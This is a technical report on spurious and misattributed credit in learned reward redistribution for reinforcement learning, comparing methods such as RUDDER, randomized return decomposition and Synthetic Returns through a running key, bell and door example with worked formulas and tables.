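# Spurious and misattributed credit in learned reward redistribution

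## What is learned reward redistribution, and what would correct credit be?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number that the environment returns after each action. In many tasks, the reward is zero until the end. For example, a program that designs molecules can test a molecule only after making the last change to it, and a game may give a reward only for the final win or loss. The agent must then work out which of its earlier actions deserve credit for the result. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem, which Marvin Minsky described in 1961.

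Learned reward redistribution is one way to deal with delayed reward. Researchers train a credit model, usually a neural network, on finished runs of the task. The model splits the delayed reward into per-step rewards meant to add up to the same total, and the agent trains on these instead of the original. This can greatly speed up learning, but a model fitted to predict success may also reward steps that tend to accompany success without causing it. Deciding whether a given per-step reward is an error requires a standard of correct credit, and the field has more than one.

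### Policies, returns and delay

An episode is one run of the task from start to finish, a sequence of states $s_t$ (the situation at step $t$), actions $a_t$ and rewards. The agent's policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ of each action in each state. The true return $G$ is the total reward the environment gives over an episode, and the goal is to find the policy with the highest expected true return, $J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G]$. Many algorithms also shrink later rewards by a discount factor, which the formulas below omit.

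The value $V(s)$ is the average return the agent gets from state $s$ onwards if it follows its policy. The action value $Q(s,a)$ is the average return if the agent first takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy. The advantage, $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, measures how much better the action is than what the policy does on average in that state.

Agents have to estimate these averages from experience, and delayed rewards make both of the usual methods less effective. Temporal-difference learning adjusts the estimate for each state towards the estimate for the next one. If the only reward comes at the end, the simplest version carries it back one step per episode, so the reward takes about a hundred episodes to affect the estimate for the first of a hundred states. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) proved that the number of updates needed to correct the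 resulting bias grows exponentially with the delay. Monte Carlo learning avoids this step-by-step process by averaging the returns of whole episodes, but every chance event in an episode then affects the average and can obscure the effect of a single action.

### The key, the bell and the door

This report uses one small example throughout. In each four-step episode, the agent enters a room, takes or leaves a key, rings a bell or stays silent, and then tries a door. Trying the door gives a reward of 10 if the agent holds the key and 0 otherwise. The state records whether the agent holds the key and whether the bell has rung. The bell is a distractor event, meaning that it does not affect the delayed reward. Unless stated otherwise, the current policy takes the key with probability 1/2 and independently rings the bell with probability 1/2.

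The agent rings the bell in both a successful episode and a failed one, but it takes the key only in the successful one. On entering, the agent can expect a return of 5. Taking the key raises the expected return to 10, and leaving it lowers the expected return to 0. Later steps don't change it because the outcome is already settled. If each step receives the change in expected return that it causes, the rewards in the successful episode are 5 for entering, 5 for taking the key, and 0 for the bell and the door. In the failed episode, they are 5 for entering, −5 for leaving the key, and 0 for the bell and the door. The totals are 10 and 0, which match the returns of the two episodes.

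The 5 for entering is the policy's average return, which the agent cannot influence within the episode. Giving 10 for taking the key and 0 for everything else would work as well, because the agent learns from the difference between taking and leaving the key, which is 10 either way.

### Paying for changes in a prediction

RUDDER, the method of Arjona-Medina and colleagues, aims at exactly this redistribution. It first collects finished episodes with their returns. It then trains a recurrent network (an LSTM, which reads a sequence step by step and keeps a memory of it) to predict the final return at every step, from the part of the episode seen so far. If $g_t$ is the prediction after step $t$, the redistributed reward for that step is the change in the prediction:

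$$\hat r_t = g_t - g_{t-1}, \qquad g_{-1} = 0.$$

A perfect predictor outputs 5, 10, 10, 10 in the successful episode, and the differences between consecutive predictions are the redistributed rewards computed above. The developers' blog, ml-jku, explains the idea with a similar story of a key, a door and a treasure. The expected return is a step function of time, and the method assigns the reward to the jumps. The theory defines a redistribution as optimal when, after every action, the expected sum of future redistributed rewards is zero. Arjona-Medina and colleagues proved that this holds exactly when the expected redistributed reward at each step equals the difference between consecutive action values, $Q(s_t,a_t) - Q(s_{t-1},a_{t-1})$. Learning then becomes very simple, because the agent can compare actions in the same state by their average immediate reward.

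RUDDER has two features that deal with prediction errors. The first is a compensation added at the end of the episode. Rewards defined as differences between consecutive predictions add up to the last prediction, $g_{T-1}$, where $T$ is the number of steps, and this may differ from the true return. The compensation equals the true return minus all the reward redistributed so far, so it removes any return mismatch, which is the sum of the redistributed reward minus the true return. This makes the new task return-equivalent to the old one, meaning that it has the same expected total reward under every policy. The new task is also strictly return-equivalent, because the totals match in every episode. (The formal definition requires only that they match on average for each sequence of states and actions, since rewards can themselves be random.) RUDDER's guarantee that the best policies stay the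 best depends on return equivalence.

The second feature is the choice of network. A network without memory has to estimate the expected return separately from each state, and any accidental difference between neighbouring estimates becomes spurious reward. An LSTM's prediction tends to stay constant until something new enters its memory, and its errors at neighbouring steps are similar enough to mostly cancel when subtracted. Arjona-Medina and colleagues also give the LSTM the differences between successive states as input, to guard against explaining away, in which a later state gets the credit for the action it records. They still list "disturbing spurious reward signals" among the method's limitations.

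### Fitting rewards that add up

The other family of credit models skips the running prediction. It looks for a per-step reward $\hat R_\theta(s,a)$, a function of the current state and action alone, whose sum over an episode comes close to the true return. Training minimises the squared gap, averaged over recorded episodes:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(G - \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \hat R_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big)^2\Big].$$

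This assumes that the return is roughly a sum of per-step contributions, as it is for the distance a robot has run or the number of products a factory has made. *Likelihood Reward Redistribution* (Xiao and Jiao, 2025) showed that the squared gap is a special case of a probabilistic model in which every step's reward has the same fixed uncertainty. Xiao and Jiao let the uncertainty vary from step to step.

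One difficulty with this approach is that many different reward functions fit equally well. In the example, the loss is zero whether the model assigns the 10 to taking the key, assigns it to trying the door with the key in hand, or splits it between the two in any proportion. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021) make a related point in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*. They call the problem ill-posed because each episode has only one return but the model must determine a reward for every step, and some solutions that fit the returns perfectly are of little use for guiding the agent.

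Their method, RRD, narrows the choice almost as a by-product of saving computation. Summing over a thousand steps for every update is expensive, so RRD draws $K$ of the $T$ steps at random, adds up their predicted rewards and scales the sum by $T/K$ to estimate the whole. The estimate is right on average but noisy, and the squared loss punishes the noise. Ren and colleagues worked out the effect exactly. The randomised loss equals the original loss plus the average over episodes of

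$$T^2 \cdot \mathrm{Var}\big[\hat R_\theta\big] \cdot \frac{1}{K}\Big(1 - \frac{K-1}{T-1}\Big),$$

where the variance runs over the steps within an episode. The added term favours rewards that are as even as possible along the episode. It vanishes when $K = T$ and is strongest when $K = 1$. In their experiments, with episodes of up to 1,000 steps, they used $K = 64$ by default.

At $K = 1$ the model has to reconstruct the return from one step at a time. If all episodes have the same length, its best solution gives each state-action pair the average of $G/T$ over the episodes that contain the pair. This is uniform division, in which each episode's return is split equally among its steps and each pair receives its average share. *Learning Guidance Rewards with Trajectory-space Smoothing* (Gangwani, Zhou and Peng, 2020) had already proposed this idea under the name IRCR. IRCR needs no credit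 network; it rescales returns to lie between 0 and 1 and assigns each pair the average rescaled return of the past episodes in which it occurred. The paper describes this credit as "non-committal", a reasonable default when there is no information about which steps mattered. IRCR does not require the rewards to sum to the return, on the grounds that their relative sizes are enough to guide the agent.

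The table applies these ideas to the two episodes. The middle rows show the most even solution that fits the returns exactly, which a light version of RRD's variance penalty would lead to. Uniform division gives each step $G/T$.

| Credit rule | Episode | Enter | Key choice | Bell step | Door | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in expected return | successful | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| | failed | 5 | −5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
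| Most even exact fit | successful | 1.25 | 2.92 | 2.92 | 2.92 | 10 |
| | failed | 1.25 | −0.42 | −0.42 | −0.42 | 0 |
| Uniform division | successful | 1.25 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 8.75 |
| | failed | 1.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.25 |

The lower four rows misattribute credit, meaning that the credit they assign differs from the steps' actual effects. The key gets too little, and the bell step gets as much as the key even though it had no effect. But an agent holding the key receives the same amount at the bell step whether or not it rings the bell, so the error gives it no incentive to ring.

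### Two standards of correct credit

Calling the first two rows of the table correct takes a position on an open question. In *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023) found broad agreement that credit informally means the influence of an action on an outcome, but no agreement on a formula for it. They also describe a trade-off between causal influence and action values. Causal influence is more reliable and holds up better when the data change, but it is notoriously hard to learn from observed associations. Action values are easier to learn because they record statistical correlation between actions and outcomes, but this also makes them more brittle.

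The standard behind RUDDER is the change in expected return under the current policy. When the whole reward comes at the end, that change has two parts:

$$Q(s_t,a_t) - Q(s_{t-1},a_{t-1}) = A(s_t,a_t) + \big[V(s_t) - Q(s_{t-1},a_{t-1})\big].$$

The bracket is the environment's contribution, because it measures whether the previous action happened to lead somewhere better or worse than expected, and the advantage is the agent's. In *Direct Advantage Estimation*, Pan, Gürtler and colleagues (2021) argue that the advantage can be read as the causal effect of an action, because it compares the expected return after the action with the expected return when the agent behaves as it normally would. They restrict the claim to tasks where the agent observes the full state, so that no hidden factor can influence both the action and the return. In *Skill or Luck?*, Pan and Schölkopf (2024) build on this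 reading to split an episode's return into what the agent's actions caused and what lay outside its control.

The rival standard measures an action's effect within one particular episode. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) replays a recorded episode in a simulator with the same random events but a different action, and takes the difference between the two outcomes as the action's effect. In the successful episode, a replay without the key returns 0 instead of 10, so the key's effect is 10. A replay without the bell still returns 10, so the bell's effect is 0. If replays draw the replacement action from the agent's own policy, half of them take the key again and the average difference is 5, the same as the advantage.

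The two standards can assign different credit when the outcome depends on chance. Suppose that the lock sticks half of the time, even for an agent with the key. Entering is now worth 2.5 and holding the key is worth 5, so under the expected-return standard, taking the key gets +2.5 in every episode, and the door step gets +5 or −5 depending on the lock. Under counterfactual replay, the credit for taking the key also depends on the lock. If the lock stuck, the return would have been 0 with or without the key, so taking the key gets no credit. If it opened, the key raised the return from 0 to 10, so taking it gets 10. Averaged over episodes, the difference is 5, which equals the gap between the action values of taking and leaving the key. The expected-return standard therefore describes an action's average effect, which is enough for choosing actions because the agent has to decide before it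 knows whether the lock will stick. Replay describes the action's effect in a particular episode, so it better explains why that episode turned out as it did. Comparing two runs that share their random events can also reduce noise in training.

Replay requires a simulator that can return to earlier states and a decision about what "the same random events" means once the replay leaves the recorded path. Li and colleagues reuse the recorded outcome as long as the state and action match, and draw a new one otherwise. Any task of the kind they study can be modelled this way, but other models would produce the same observable behaviour with different counterfactuals, so the credit depends partly on the choice of model.

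They also list criteria that any causal credit should meet. An action should get credit if and only if it affects the outcome, with more credit for larger effects and less if the baseline policy would have taken the action anyway. To share credit among actions that work together, they use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages an action's contribution over all the combinations of other actions one might replace. By their scoring, RUDDER's credits add up as required but can go to actions that had no effect on the outcome, while their method meets every criterion. This is weaker evidence for their method than it seems, because they chose criteria that Shapley values satisfy. Still, it is hard to dispute that an action with no effect should get no credit, and this report calls credit that violates this criterion spurious.

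### Why odd-looking credit can be right

The change in expected return depends on what the agent would otherwise have done and on what it will do next. If the policy takes the key nine times out of ten, entering is worth 9, taking the key earns +1 and leaving it earns −9. If the policy always takes the key, taking it earns 0, even though the key is still just as necessary, because the expected return already assumed the agent would take it.

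Counterfactual credit has the same dependence when a policy chooses the replacement actions. Li and colleagues showed this in DoorKey, a small grid world where the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, which takes at least 13 steps. When the baseline policy acts at random, nearly every step gets similar credit, since each has to be right for the agent to succeed. If the baseline instead follows the shortest path but ignores walls, the credit goes to fetching the key, unlocking the door and the moves in the first room that the baseline would have got wrong, while the steps after the door get almost none.

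A distractor can correctly earn credit. Suppose the order in the example is reversed, so that the bell comes before the key, and the agent habitually takes the key nine times out of ten after ringing the bell but only once in ten after staying silent. If it rings half of the time, the expected return on entering is still 5. Ringing raises the expected return to 9 and so earns +4, although the bell has no connection to the door. This credit is correct because, given the agent's current behavior, ringing makes it more likely to take the key. Replaying the episode without the ring would also give the bell credit if the agent could react to the silence, but would give it none if the later choice of the key were held fixed.

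But such credit goes out of date. Once the agent has learned to take the key every time, the correct credit for ringing is 0, but a credit model trained on the old episodes will still assign it 4. The model will also assign only 1 to taking the key after ringing, but 9 to taking it after silence, so that the credits in every successful episode still add up to 10.

### Noise, and a change of goal

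Whether an error of this kind matters depends on the totals. Let $M$ be the return mismatch of an episode. An agent trained on redistributed reward then maximises

$$\hat J(\pi) = J(\pi) + \mathbb{E}_\pi[M].$$

If the mismatch is zero on average under every policy, the two objectives are equal and the task is return-equivalent. Wrong credit can then make learning slower and noisier, but it cannot change which policy is best. For example, if RUDDER's prediction jumps from 10 to 12 when the bell rings and falls back to 10 at the door, the agent receives +2 at the bell and −2 at the door, so it gains nothing over the whole episode by ringing.

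This protection covers only agents that count the whole episode. The simplest way of learning with RUDDER values an action by its average immediate redistributed reward, which is valid when the redistribution is optimal. An agent trained this way would learn to ring the bell and would ignore the 2 it loses at the door. Arjona-Medina and colleagues also give a variant that estimates future redistributed rewards and corrects for them.

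A mismatch that differs between policies is more serious, but it doesn't always change which policy is best. Under uniform division, a policy that takes the key with probability $p$ has a redistributed return of $1.25 + 7.5p$, while its true return is $10p$. The totals are wrong for almost every policy, but taking the key every time is still best. The order of two policies reverses only when the worse one gains more from the mismatch than it loses in true return. Suppose that ringing the bell lowers the true return by 1, and that the credit model adds 2 for ringing and never subtracts it later. Taking the key without ringing has a return of 10 on both measures. Taking the key and ringing has a true return of 9 but a redistributed return of 11, so the agent will learn to ring. If ringing lowered the true return by 3, the same faulty credit would give ringing a redistributed return of only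 9, and not ringing would still be better.

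## Why does an event that merely accompanies success receive credit?

A credit model is trained on episodes and their returns, with no direct record of what caused each return. Any division of credit that reproduces the returns has a low training error. Crediting an event that occurs mostly in successful episodes helps to reproduce the returns, whether or not the event contributed to the success. The bell in the running example can receive credit in this way for several reasons, and more data would remove the error for only some of them.

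### Two events that always occur together

Suppose that the agent rings the bell exactly when it takes the key, and does both in half of its episodes. Let $K$ be 1 if the agent takes the key and 0 otherwise, and let $B$ do the same for the bell. The return is $10K$, and a simple additive credit model predicts it as

$$\hat G = w_K K + w_B B.$$

Since $B = K$ in every episode, the prediction is $(w_K + w_B)K$, and the average squared error is $\tfrac12(10 - w_K - w_B)^2$. This is zero whenever the two weights add up to 10. The splits (10, 0), (5, 5) and (0, 10) therefore fit equally well, and more episodes of the same kind would not show which is right.

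The choice then depends on the training procedure. Many procedures add a small penalty on squared weights, $\lambda(w_K^2 + w_B^2)$, to keep the weights from growing large. Any split that adds up to 10 has the form $(5+d,\ 5-d)$, and its squares add up to $50 + 2d^2$, which is smallest at $d = 0$. The penalty therefore favors an equal split, with each weight at $5/(1+\lambda)$, slightly below 5. Gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the error, reaches (5, 5) without any penalty if both weights start at zero, because they then receive identical updates. A penalty on absolute values would not distinguish between splits without negative weights, since $|w_K| + |w_B|$ equals 10 for all of them.

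*Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (2020) uses the general form of this calculation. It treats the return as a noisy sum of unknown per-step rewards and estimates them by regularised least squares. If the matrix $D$ has a row for each episode and a column for each event, and $\mathbf{G}$ lists the returns, the estimate is

$$\hat{\mathbf r} = (D^\top D + \lambda I)^{-1} D^\top \mathbf{G},$$

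where $I$ is the identity matrix. If two columns of $D$ are identical, $D^\top D$ has no inverse, and without the penalty there is no unique estimate. The penalty makes the formula solvable by dividing the credit evenly between the identical columns, which has nothing to do with what either event caused.

The next table applies the three splits to everything the agent could do. Only the first and last rows occur in the training data.

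| What the agent does | True return | Paid under (10, 0) | Paid under (5, 5) | Paid under (0, 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the key and rings | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Takes the key only | 10 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Rings only | 0 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under (5, 5), an agent still gets the most reward by both taking the key and ringing, so the error is harmless if ringing doesn't lower the true return. If ringing lowered it by 1, the agent would still ring, because it would gain 5 and lose 1. Under (0, 10), taking the key adds nothing to the agent's reward, so even a tiny penalty for picking it up would lead the agent to leave it behind.

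*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a general criterion for when such ambiguity matters. Several reward functions can fit the same data equally well, even if the data are unlimited, but this is harmless if they all lead to the same result in the intended use. The paper's proofs concern rewards learned from demonstrations and from comparisons between episodes, but the criterion is just as useful here. A credit model can credit either taking the key or trying the door with the key in hand, and the choice is harmless because no policy can do one without the other. The choice between the key and the bell matters because the agent can easily do one without the other once it changes its behaviour.

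### A cause that the model does not receive

If the bell rings in 90% of the episodes in which the agent takes the key and in 10% of the others, the ambiguity disappears, provided that the credit model receives both events as inputs. Episodes with the key but no bell return 10, and episodes with the bell but no key return 0, so only a split of 10 for the key and 0 for the bell fits both. Together, these episodes make up a tenth of the data. The chance of seeing none of them is about 12% in 20 episodes and about 0.003% in 100. More data therefore resolves the ambiguity, as long as each event sometimes occurs without the other.

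The result is very different if the model does not receive the key. It then has to predict the return from the bell alone. The agent takes the key and the bell rings in 45% of episodes, while the bell rings without the key in 5%, so the bell rings in half of all episodes. Of the episodes with the bell, 90% also include the key, and their average return is 9. Of the silent episodes, 10% include the key, and their average return is 1. The best fit is

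$$\hat G = 1 + 8B.$$

The bell earns a coefficient of 8 although it has no effect at all. The same number follows from the standard formula for a regression coefficient, the covariance of the bell and the return divided by the variance of the bell:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(B, G)}{\mathrm{Var}(B)} = \frac{10 \times (0.45 - 0.5 \times 0.5)}{0.5 \times 0.5} = \frac{2}{0.25} = 8.$$

Here more data does not help. It only brings the estimate closer to 8.

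The key is a confounder in this example because it influences both the bell and the return. Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Reinforcement Learning*, use sailors, fruit and scurvy to explain the problem as a confusion of two questions: how healthy are the sailors who happened to eat fruit, and how healthy would all the sailors be if someone made them eat it? The second quantity is usually written with the do-operator. The average return in episodes where the bell rang is $\mathbb{E}[G \mid B=1] = 9$, but the average return if someone made it ring in every episode is $\mathbb{E}[G \mid do(B=1)] = 5$. Keeping it silent in every episode also gives 5, so the bell has no effect on the average return.

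An agent's actions can be confounded, even though the agent chooses them itself, when the choice depends on something that the credit model does not receive. If the agent rang the bell at random, ringing would have no correlation with the key. Such dependence can arise if the recorded episodes come from human operators who knew more than the log contains, or if the agent has a memory and the credit model receives only the current observation. Deng and colleagues likewise name learning from recorded data and partial observability as the settings where agents are especially susceptible to spurious correlations.

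Correct and spurious credit can even arise from identical data. In the earlier example, the agent reaches the bell before the key and usually takes the key only after ringing, so ringing correctly receives +4. In a second case, a lamp is on in half of the episodes. The agent rings whenever the lamp is on, and it takes the key nine times out of ten when the lamp is on and once in ten when it is off, regardless of whether it rang the bell. If the records omit the lamp, they look the same as before. A running prediction like RUDDER's will again rise from 5 to 9 at the ring and assign +4, but the credit is now spurious, because ringing with the lamp off would not make the agent more likely to take the key. No calculation on those records can distinguish the two cases, but recording the lamp or ringing the bell at random would.

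### Correlations that come from the agent's habits

In these examples, the correlation between the bell and the key depends on how the agent behaves and changes as the agent learns. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek call this policy confounding in *Bad Habits* (2023). A policy influences both earlier and later observations, so it can make one observation a reliable sign of another even though the environment does not link them.

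Suau and colleagues demonstrated this in a small maze. The agent sees a green or purple signal at the start and must walk to the goal of the same colour at the far end, with a reward of +1 for the correct goal and −1 for the wrong one. A trained agent takes one path after a green signal and another after a purple one, so its location reveals the colour and it no longer needs to remember the signal. They tested agents in a version of the maze with ice that pushed them from one path onto the other. Agents trained with PPO, an algorithm that learns only from the current policy's episodes, did well on the ice early in training but got worse as they settled into fixed paths.

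DQN agents, which also learn from stored experience, kept choosing the right goal when the store held 100,000 steps, but they too began to fail when it held only the latest 10,000. Data from when the agent behaved differently helps, because more data from a settled policy repeats the same correlation. These experiments tested agents, not credit models, but a credit model trained on the settled agents' episodes would face the same problem, since the location predicts the reward as accurately as the signal does.

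Mixing old and new episodes can also create a correlation. Suppose an early policy takes the key and rings the bell with probability 0.1 each, a later policy does each with probability 0.9, and the two choices are independent under both policies. Within either policy's episodes, ringing the bell is independent of the return. In an equal mixture of the two, both events happen together in 41% of episodes, and the formula above gives the bell a coefficient of $10 \times (0.41 - 0.25)/0.25 = 6.4$ if the model's input omits the key. The stage of training is the confounder, because a ring suggests that the episode came from the more skilled policy. A large store of old episodes therefore helps when the model's input includes the real cause, but can increase spurious credit when it does not.

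The way an agent uses returns also affects how quickly habits form. *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) compares updates based on action values with updates based on advantages. The two agree on average but can differ on a small batch of episodes, which may contain only the agent's usual behaviour. Suau proved that using the advantage scales each update by one minus the probability of that state and action, given the features of the state that the agent's network uses, so frequent behaviour gets smaller updates. In three small environments, agents trained on advantages coped with departures from their usual paths, while agents trained on action values did not. Using advantages makes the agent less likely to form the habit, but a credit model fitted to whole episodes would still learn any correlation they contain.

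### Events that are easier to detect

Even if the model receives the real cause and the data identify it, training may credit the accompanying event first. In the earlier example, the bell rings in 90% of key episodes and 10% of others. Suppose the model receives both events, but the bell is loud and enters the network as 3 when it rings, while the key enters as 1. Only the split (10, 0) fits the data exactly, but gradient descent from zero starts by giving most of the credit to the bell. The bell's input is three times as large, so its weight receives larger updates, and each unit of that weight changes the prediction three times as much. At the start, the bell's credit grows about seven times as fast as the key's.

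With small steps and the average return fitted separately, the bell's credit peaks at 6.6, when the key's credit is only 1.8. By then the bell accounts for much of the return, and the remaining error is too small to correct the split quickly. The bell's credit falls below 1 only after about 17 times as many steps as it took to peak. If the bell and the key always occurred together, the split would stay at 9 for the bell and 1 for the key. More data corrects this error if the two events sometimes occur separately, but only if training continues long after the model has begun to predict well.

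These figures hold for a linear model, and a deep network will not follow them exactly. But *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) describes a similar problem in reward models, which score a language model's responses during training. Their scores can depend on a response's length or style, although neither causes the true reward. Length is also much easier for a network to measure than quality.

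### Synthetic Returns

Raposo, Ritter and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment*, built a credit method directly on a regression of this kind. At each step $t$, a network computes a prediction $p_t$ of the current reward from the current state and all earlier states of the episode:

$$p_t = b(s_t) + g(s_t)\,\big[c(s_0) + c(s_1) + \dots + c(s_{t-1})\big].$$

Training minimises the squared gap between $p_t$ and the actual reward $r_t$. The term $b(s_t)$ is the part of the reward predicted from the current state alone. The function $c(s_k)$ is the contribution of an earlier state, and the gate $g(s_t)$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much earlier contributions count at the current step. In the running example, a good solution would open the gate only at the door and would give a high value of $c$ to the state just after the agent takes the key.

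Since $c$ needs only one state as input, the agent can compute it on entering that state, long before the reward arrives. This value is the synthetic return. The agent then trains on a mixture of synthetic returns and real rewards,

$$\tilde r_t = \alpha\, c(s_t) + \beta\, r_t,$$

with fixed weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The method has no equivalent of RUDDER's final compensation, so the agent's pay need not add up to the true return. It can also count a reward twice, once as a synthetic return and again when it arrives. Raposo and colleagues acknowledge this but saw no harm from it in their experiments. They used strong discounting on tasks with long delays, so the later payment had little influence on the early action.

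Raposo and colleagues added synthetic returns to IMPALA, a standard reinforcement learning agent, and compared the result with IMPALA alone. The simplest test was a chain of 17 states. The agent starts in the middle, moves left or right for ten steps, and then receives a reward of 1 only if it visited a trigger state seven steps to the right. The researchers blocked ordinary learning from carrying the reward back to earlier steps, so IMPALA alone failed, while the version with synthetic returns reliably solved the task. The synthetic return peaked at the trigger state and stayed near zero elsewhere. The agent must pass through the states before the trigger to reach it, so those states accompany success too. But the agent often visits them without reaching the trigger, and it can reach the trigger without going beyond it, so the data vary enough to separate the trigger from its neighbours.

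The second test was Catch, a game in which the agent moves a paddle to catch falling balls. Raposo and colleagues held back the score for 20 balls until the end of the episode. With synthetic returns, the agent learned to catch all 20 within 60 million steps, while IMPALA alone averaged 13 after 200 million. The synthetic return rose at each catch and dipped slightly at each miss. An additive model suits this task well because the final score is a sum of separate catches.

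In the key-to-door task, the agent has 15 steps in a room with a key, then 60 steps in a room with apples, which are distractors that give a reward of 1 each. It then reaches a door that gives a reward of 5 if the agent has the key. Agents with and without synthetic returns both learned to collect the apples, but only the agent with synthetic returns also took the key consistently. Its synthetic return rose when it took the key and stayed close to zero while it collected apples. This agent also solved a version in which opening the door gave no reward but ended a penalty of 1 per step, and another in which it had to choose between two keys that led to penalties of different sizes.

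This is good evidence that the method can ignore unrelated rewards during a long delay, but much weaker evidence that it avoids spurious credit. The task scatters the apples at random, independently of the key, so they add noise to the total return but do not predict whether the door will open. A test for the error of crediting the bell would need an apple that appears mostly after the agent has taken the key.

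### Skiing on synthetic returns alone

The most striking result came from the Atari game Skiing, in which the player steers downhill through a series of gates and receives the penalty for all missed gates as a lump sum at the end. Raposo and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0, so the agent trained only on synthetic returns and not on the game's own reward. They also trained $b$ first, then used the earlier states to predict only the part of the reward that $b$ did not predict, which worked better here than fitting both at once.

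The agent reached human performance in under 1.5 billion steps, while IMPALA alone failed to learn. Agent57, which as far as Raposo and colleagues know was the first deep reinforcement learning agent to play Skiing at a human level, needed 43.5 billion steps in its best run. Since the agent received no reward from the game, the learned credit must have been accurate enough to replace the real objective. But the published curves show only the best four of 40 runs with randomly drawn settings, and Raposo and colleagues report that results varied considerably even between runs with similar settings. The experiment therefore shows that training on learned credit alone can work, but not that it usually does.

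Raposo and colleagues note that when several earlier states predict the same reward, as the bell and the key do, their regression leaves "which state 'gets credit'" "unconstrained". They suggest, but did not test, a fix in which the earliest state predicts as much of the reward as it can, the next state predicts what remains, and so on. This would make the answer unique, though not necessarily correct. If the bell came first and always accompanied the key, it would receive all 10. If it accompanied the key only 90% of the time, the bell would receive 8 and the key 3.6, even though a joint regression on the same data would correctly give the bell 0 and the key 10.

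The gate adds an ambiguity of its own. Doubling every contribution and halving the gate leaves the prediction unchanged, so the data do not determine the size of the synthetic returns. The method also assumes that each state contributes to only one later state, and it takes no account of how often that later state recurs. If the key opened three doors worth 10 each, an ideal gate would be fully open at each door and the key would receive a synthetic return of 10, although it is worth 30. (An agent that could return to a credited state might also collect its synthetic return repeatedly.)

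*Contrastive Retrospection* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2022), which introduces a rival method, also tests Synthetic Returns. In its grid world, the agent must collect every key and pass through every door to succeed. Synthetic Returns solved the task with one key, but its performance collapsed as the number of keys grew, and so did RUDDER's. Additive credit may be part of the reason. If an agent takes each of $n$ keys with probability 1/2 and receives 10 only when it has all of them, the best additive fit gives each key $10/2^{n-1}$, which is 10 for one key but only 1.25 for four. This cannot be the whole explanation, because RUDDER's network is not restricted to adding up separate contributions. Synthetic Returns also failed in a 3D task where the agent first had to pick up a flat object, which could be a box or a table in one of several colours. Sun and colleagues attribute this failure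 to the variety of objects, because no single state marks the step that success depends on.

### Information from outside the returns

If the returns do not determine the credit, the missing information must come from another source. *Beyond Temporal Proximity* (Corcoll, Wei and Gilligan-Lee, 2026) uses the general knowledge of a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model reads an episode, lists the earlier events that plausibly led to the outcome and gives each a weight. A fixed rule then moves the reward to those events in proportion to their weights. The step can be repeated to move reward further back, to the causes of those events. The rule only moves reward, so the undiscounted total of each episode does not change.

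In Crafter, a survival game about gathering materials and making tools, one episode had a return of 4. The first round of redistribution moved it to collecting wood, making a wooden sword and collecting stone. The second moved some of it to placing a table and making a pickaxe, which had made the later steps possible. In WordCraft, a game about combining items into new ones, Corcoll and colleagues trained one agent on credit from a language model and another on credit derived from the true recipes. On the harder of two levels, the agent with the language model's credit scored almost as well as the one with credit from the recipes. An agent using LaRe, in which a language model designs features and a network fits them to the returns, barely learned.

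A language model with such knowledge would probably not credit a bell for opening a lock. But the recipes in both games largely follow common sense. In an environment where ringing the bell really did release the lock, the same knowledge could lead the model to credit the key. The method would not correct this error from the returns, because it does not fit its weights to them.

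## How does the information stored in states distort credit?

To act well, an agent needs states that record what it has already done. For example, knowing whether it holds the key helps it decide whether to try a door. These records can distort credit in two opposite ways. A model that predicts the return may infer it from the record and give no credit to the action that produced the record. A method that works backwards from a later state may credit every action the state records, including those that had nothing to do with the reward.

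### The record takes the action's credit

In the running example, the state at the door shows whether the agent holds the key, and this alone determines the return. A credit model can therefore predict every return perfectly without using the earlier action. Suppose its prediction stays at the average of 5 until the door, then moves to 10 or 0. The table shows the successful episode under RUDDER's rule, which gives reward for changes in the prediction.

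| | Enter | Key choice | Bell step | Door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State shows the key (1 = yes) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Change in that entry | 0 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Prediction read from the door state | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Resulting credit | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Correct credit | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

This is explaining away. The door step receives the 5 that belongs to taking the key, and in the failed episode it receives the −5 that belongs to leaving it. The redistributed rewards still sum to the true return, so the best policy does not change. But the agent learns the consequence of its choice no earlier than in the original task, and the redistribution was meant to avoid that delay.

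An agent can never hold the key at the door without having taken it, so the state's record of the key matches the action under every policy, and more varied data would not separate them. Such data can separate ringing the bell from taking the key, because it can include episodes where the agent rings the bell without taking the key.

A model that predicted the return perfectly at every step would not make this error, because its prediction would have to rise to 10 as soon as the agent took the key. Training enforces this only loosely. Arjona-Medina and colleagues give later prediction errors more weight, and the last one the most, because less of the episode is still uncertain by then. A network can therefore reach a low error by using the record at the end of the episode.

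Credit models that fit per-step rewards to the total have a related problem that grows with the length of the episode. Of the fits that match the total exactly, the most even one spreads the 10 across all $m$ steps that reveal the choice, including the choice itself. The immediate reward for taking the key is then only $10/m$ higher than for leaving it, or 0.1 if $m$ is 100.

### Feeding the model changes instead of states

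To fix this, RUDDER replaces the states in the model's input with the differences between consecutive state-action pairs. In the second row of the table, the key appears only when the agent picks it up, and the entry at the door is 0 in both successful and failed episodes. To predict the return, the network has to store the pickup in its memory when it happens, and its prediction changes at that point.

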